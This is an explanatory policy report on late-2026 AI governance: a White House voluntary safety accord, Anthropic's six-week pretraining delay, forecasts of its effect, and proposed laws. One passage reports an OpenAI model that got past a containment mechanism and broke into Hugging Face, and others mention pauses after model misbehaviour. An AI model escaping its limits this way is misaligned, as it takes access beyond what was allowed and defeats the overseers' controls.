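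At first the accord had no deadlines either. A White House task force on AI formally adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After it met the six companies on 3 December, the White House published these dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

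| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that checks how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board on compliance |

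The last promise is worded more weakly than the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts on 31 December will arrive up to a month before the company must have the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

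### Whether the accord limits the pace

None of the four layers limits how much compute a lab may use, how capable its models may become or how soon it may release them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models between the signing and early December without breaking any promise in the accord.

A strict auditor could slow a lab down indirectly, but the accord makes this unlikely. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's text, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could find that a company's monitoring worked as designed and still think the model too dangerous to release. If the monitoring had failed, the company would have to fix it but could keep training in the meantime. Anthropic's 2023 policy was much stricter, because it required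 the company to stop until the safeguards were ready.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that all six signatories already had several of the promised practices in place, and that existing controls do not always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had first got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the open web. The accord's best feature is its outside checks, which could find such weaknesses earlier. These checks may also make more difference at Meta and SpaceXAI than at Anthropic, which had already promised to let evaluators work inside the company.

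The accord could also make a later slowdown easier. Auditors who already know how each lab trains its models could help to check a common limit, and the companies could discuss one at their regular meetings. But signing the accord does not exempt them from antitrust law. If the six used those meetings to agree on a pace, customers could sue them, as they did after the September statements.

### Why the government has not set a common limit

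In a prisoner's dilemma, all developers are better off under a rule that binds every one of them, but a rule that binds only one harms that developer and helps its rivals, so it has a strong reason to oppose the rule. The June order restricted only Anthropic, although it applied to sales rather than training.

Compared with a common limit, each of the government's measures in 2026 lacked something:

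| Measure | Who it applied to | Compulsory? | What it could delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Developers of the most advanced models | No | A model's release, by up to 30 days |
| Export directive, 12 June | Anthropic | Yes | Foreigners' access to two finished models |
| Accord, 29 September | Six companies | No | Nothing directly |

The administration's best reason for refusing to limit AI is that an American limit would not bind China. If AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a president who slowed it down without an agreement with Beijing could be blamed for losing it. The abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it useful for defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in, but it can also help the owner fix the flaws first. The June executive order reflects both uses, since it gives infrastructure operators early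 access and sets up a clearinghouse at the Treasury to find vulnerabilities and distribute the repairs. But the military argument supports a limit brief enough to preserve the American lead, or one that Beijing also accepts, better than it supports no limit at all.

Economic growth is a weaker reason. Trump treats AI investment as a source of growth, and at the September lunch he repeated his support for building data centres quickly. But Furman's estimates suggest that letting data-centre spending level off would cost the economy little, and a limit on training might cost even less. A fall in share prices would do more political damage, especially just before an election. Data centres were also becoming a political problem, because many communities blamed them for higher electricity bills.

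A slowdown had public support. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. However, people give up nothing by answering a poll, and they may care more about prices or jobs when they vote.

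The industry has far more money and better access than those voters. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump, in 2025. Greg Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. He was also an early backer of Leading the Future, a group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Google, SpaceX and Meta sponsored the launch of a government AI tool on the day of the accord.

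It is hard to say how much this money influenced the policy. Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order during the 2024 campaign, before any of these donations, so they can't be the origin of his views. Industry influence is easier to see in the details. The review period in drafts of the June executive order shrank by two thirds while companies were objecting to it, and the chief executive of one signatory wrote the September accord. The industry is also divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

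The June order is also a reason to be cautious about giving the government more power. Officials cut off a company's product within hours, without publishing their reasons, and the president had already quarrelled with that company. A power to halt training would be more useful still to a president who wanted to reward or punish particular companies. A law could reduce this danger by applying to every model above a stated level of capability, requiring officials to give their reasons, and letting courts review the decision quickly.

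Only Congress can pass such a law. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, but Congress had not enacted it by July. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which makes a stricter law more likely from January 2027. Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

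## Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, November 2026

Any new law was still months away when Amodei announced, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier. Earlier pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI had followed misbehaviour by their models, but he said no incident had prompted this one. Forecasters who modelled the delay think it will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two or three days.

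### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Anthropic announced several separate measures, which news reports sometimes merged. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain, and a different pause covers releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, incorrectly describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

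| Measure | What it holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training the next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters against misuse improve |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable | 14 days after training |
| Staff moves | Work on capabilities by dozens of technical staff, with over 100 more to follow | Indefinitely for the first group |

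Anthropic wants to use the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), an excerpt from a TechCrunch report, lists some of the work: building restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning the data and practice tasks that models learn from, and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own. The company had already fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Parekh, and its own models had found many of them. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

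The release pause has no end date. Anthropic had found that its classifiers were not good enough at blocking misuse of more capable models. It also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

Anthropic kept its existing models on sale and continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. During the 14-day wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic has not committed to keeping any of them.

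Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic, and they could settle the question if they are allowed to see the training schedule and publish their findings.

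### What the delay costs Anthropic

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are usually at most a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese labs is seldom more than six to twelve months. The table shows how much of a lead six weeks would use up if Anthropic made up none of the delay.

| Lead over the next developer | Share used up by six weeks |
|---|---|
| Two months | 69% |
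| Three months | 46% |
| Six months | 23% |
| Twelve months | 12% |

The delay therefore matters more for Anthropic's position against OpenAI than for the American lead over China. Claude Fable 5.2 was about three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's last release had gained five points, and another gain of that size would put OpenAI ahead.

News coverage of the delay gave no estimate of lost revenue, but a rough upper limit can be worked out from Anthropic's accounts. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth depended on new pretraining runs and came six weeks late, revenue would later be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.7 billion a quarter based on third-quarter revenue. If only a third of the growth depended on new runs, the loss would be about $1 billion a quarter.

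Anthropic wouldn't start to incur this loss until the delayed model would have gone on sale. In the meantime, it can earn money by using the chips to serve customers, since it has been short of compute. The release pause may cost more at first because it delays models that are closer to ready.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, which added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The delay may not explain the rise, because Nolan writes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to the findings. Work of this kind gives Anthropic a strong reason to secure its weights, whether or not it prompted the delay.

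### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The estimate comes from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei. The group has a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In that model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

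The delay shrinks mainly because the estimate assumes that research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep testing designs and improving training methods with the models they have, and the January run can use what they learn. But they go six weeks without the help of a better model.

A calculation much cruder than the AI Futures Project's own shows how small that loss can be. If the next model made research 6% faster than the current one does, researchers would do as much in 42 days with the next model as in 44.5 days with the current one. Getting it six weeks late would therefore set them back about two and a half days. If it made research 50% faster, they would lose 21 days of progress at the current model's speed. If Anthropic had stopped all research on capabilities, it would have lost the full six weeks.

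The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the AI Futures Project's model than the six-week delay, because it applies again each time a better model appears. Lifland gives these medians:

| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

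Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for superintelligence and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays add up because each wait makes the next AI model arrive later, but the total stays limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

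Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only large improvements would delay AI less, and a lab might avoid it by splitting a large improvement into several small ones. The medians also come from very wide ranges of possible outcomes.

They also depend on how soon AI takes over research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That forecast is bold, but the main reason for the small estimate doesn't depend on the date, since delaying one training run slows progress only a little while the rest of the research continues.

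The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses the time. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal before it trains a more dangerous model, the delay will have been useful even if that model's successors arrive almost on schedule.

### How automated research changes a lead

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work. The estimate measures who led the work, so it doesn't directly show how much faster the company was working.

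After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

The two estimates are consistent only if Claude also helps a lot with work that people lead. If it did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast as before.

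Faster research can lengthen a lead or make it easier to lose. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B at the old pace of research. If A doubles its speed for six months and B doesn't, A's lead grows to nine months of old-pace progress. A could then stop for six weeks and still be more than seven months ahead. If both labs double their speed, the gap stays the same size, but B can cover it in about six weeks, so A would lose its whole lead by stopping for that long.

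The leading American labs probably resemble the second case, because their best models are close in ability and all of them use AI in research, so each has reason to fear even a short stop. Anthropic avoided most of this danger by letting research continue, but this is also why the delay does little to slow dangerous capabilities. Amodei's view that six weeks is a long time to postpone a product is compatible with Lifland's view that the delay barely slows the research.

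### How rivals and critics responded

OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

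Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing such a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI better.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would help, but less than other limits. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss advances made after pretraining. The paper adds that a developer could cheat, for example by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z, so that it would score badly on ordinary text.

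OpenAI had already lost training time to its own pauses in August and September, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI about as much as the delay would slow Anthropic. If so, neither lab gained much on the other. Lotz, Nolan and Ortutay mention no matching delay at Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

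Critics mostly thought the step was too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice was to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He singled out the 14-day wait, which would add up to only 12 weeks even over six more generations of Claude, an assumption he considers optimistic.

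The same commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic by arguing that it shouldn't stop alone if things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and a 60% chance when another lab does. This is a reasonable argument against giving up the lead for good, provided Anthropic is that much safer and doesn't make other labs hurry. It is a weaker argument against waiting a month or two, because Anthropic might not lose the lead by doing so.

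### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei wants the government to impose a stronger version of these measures on every company at or near the frontier. His outline has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
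3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

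The fourth principle explains why Amodei wants a law to bind every lab. A lab that waited 60 to 90 days alone would do its research with an older model while competitors used their newest. The leads between American labs are about that long. If they all had to wait, none would gain on the others. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he proposes. He said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

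Amodei also wants officials to follow a defined process when they block models, so that they can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had experienced something like this with the June order. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, but adds that liability alone can't make AI safe because the incentives don't line up.

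The fifth principle resembles Anthropic's abandoned promise of 2023, except that it would apply to everyone. That answers the objection that careless American rivals would carry on. It doesn't address Anthropic's other stated reason for abandoning the promise, that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, and a company's lawyers would dispute the result.

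For this reason the AI Futures Project prefers to limit the share of compute that labs use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example in which a lab cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. Auditors could check how a lab uses its chips more easily than they could judge whether a model is safe, though a lab might still label capabilities work as safety research. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on compute but more enthusiastic about tying progress to safeguards, because that rewards companies for building safer technology.

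Neither kind of American law would bind China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an American slowdown to slow Chinese labs too. But Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause, although in September he hoped to gain an extra year or two.

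A 60-day wait would not gain that much time. If Gould and Bostock's result is extended in a straight line, regulators would have to make labs wait about six months after each new model to delay superintelligence by one year. Amodei estimates that the whole American lead is a year at most, so a delay that long would be hard to sustain unless China slowed down too.
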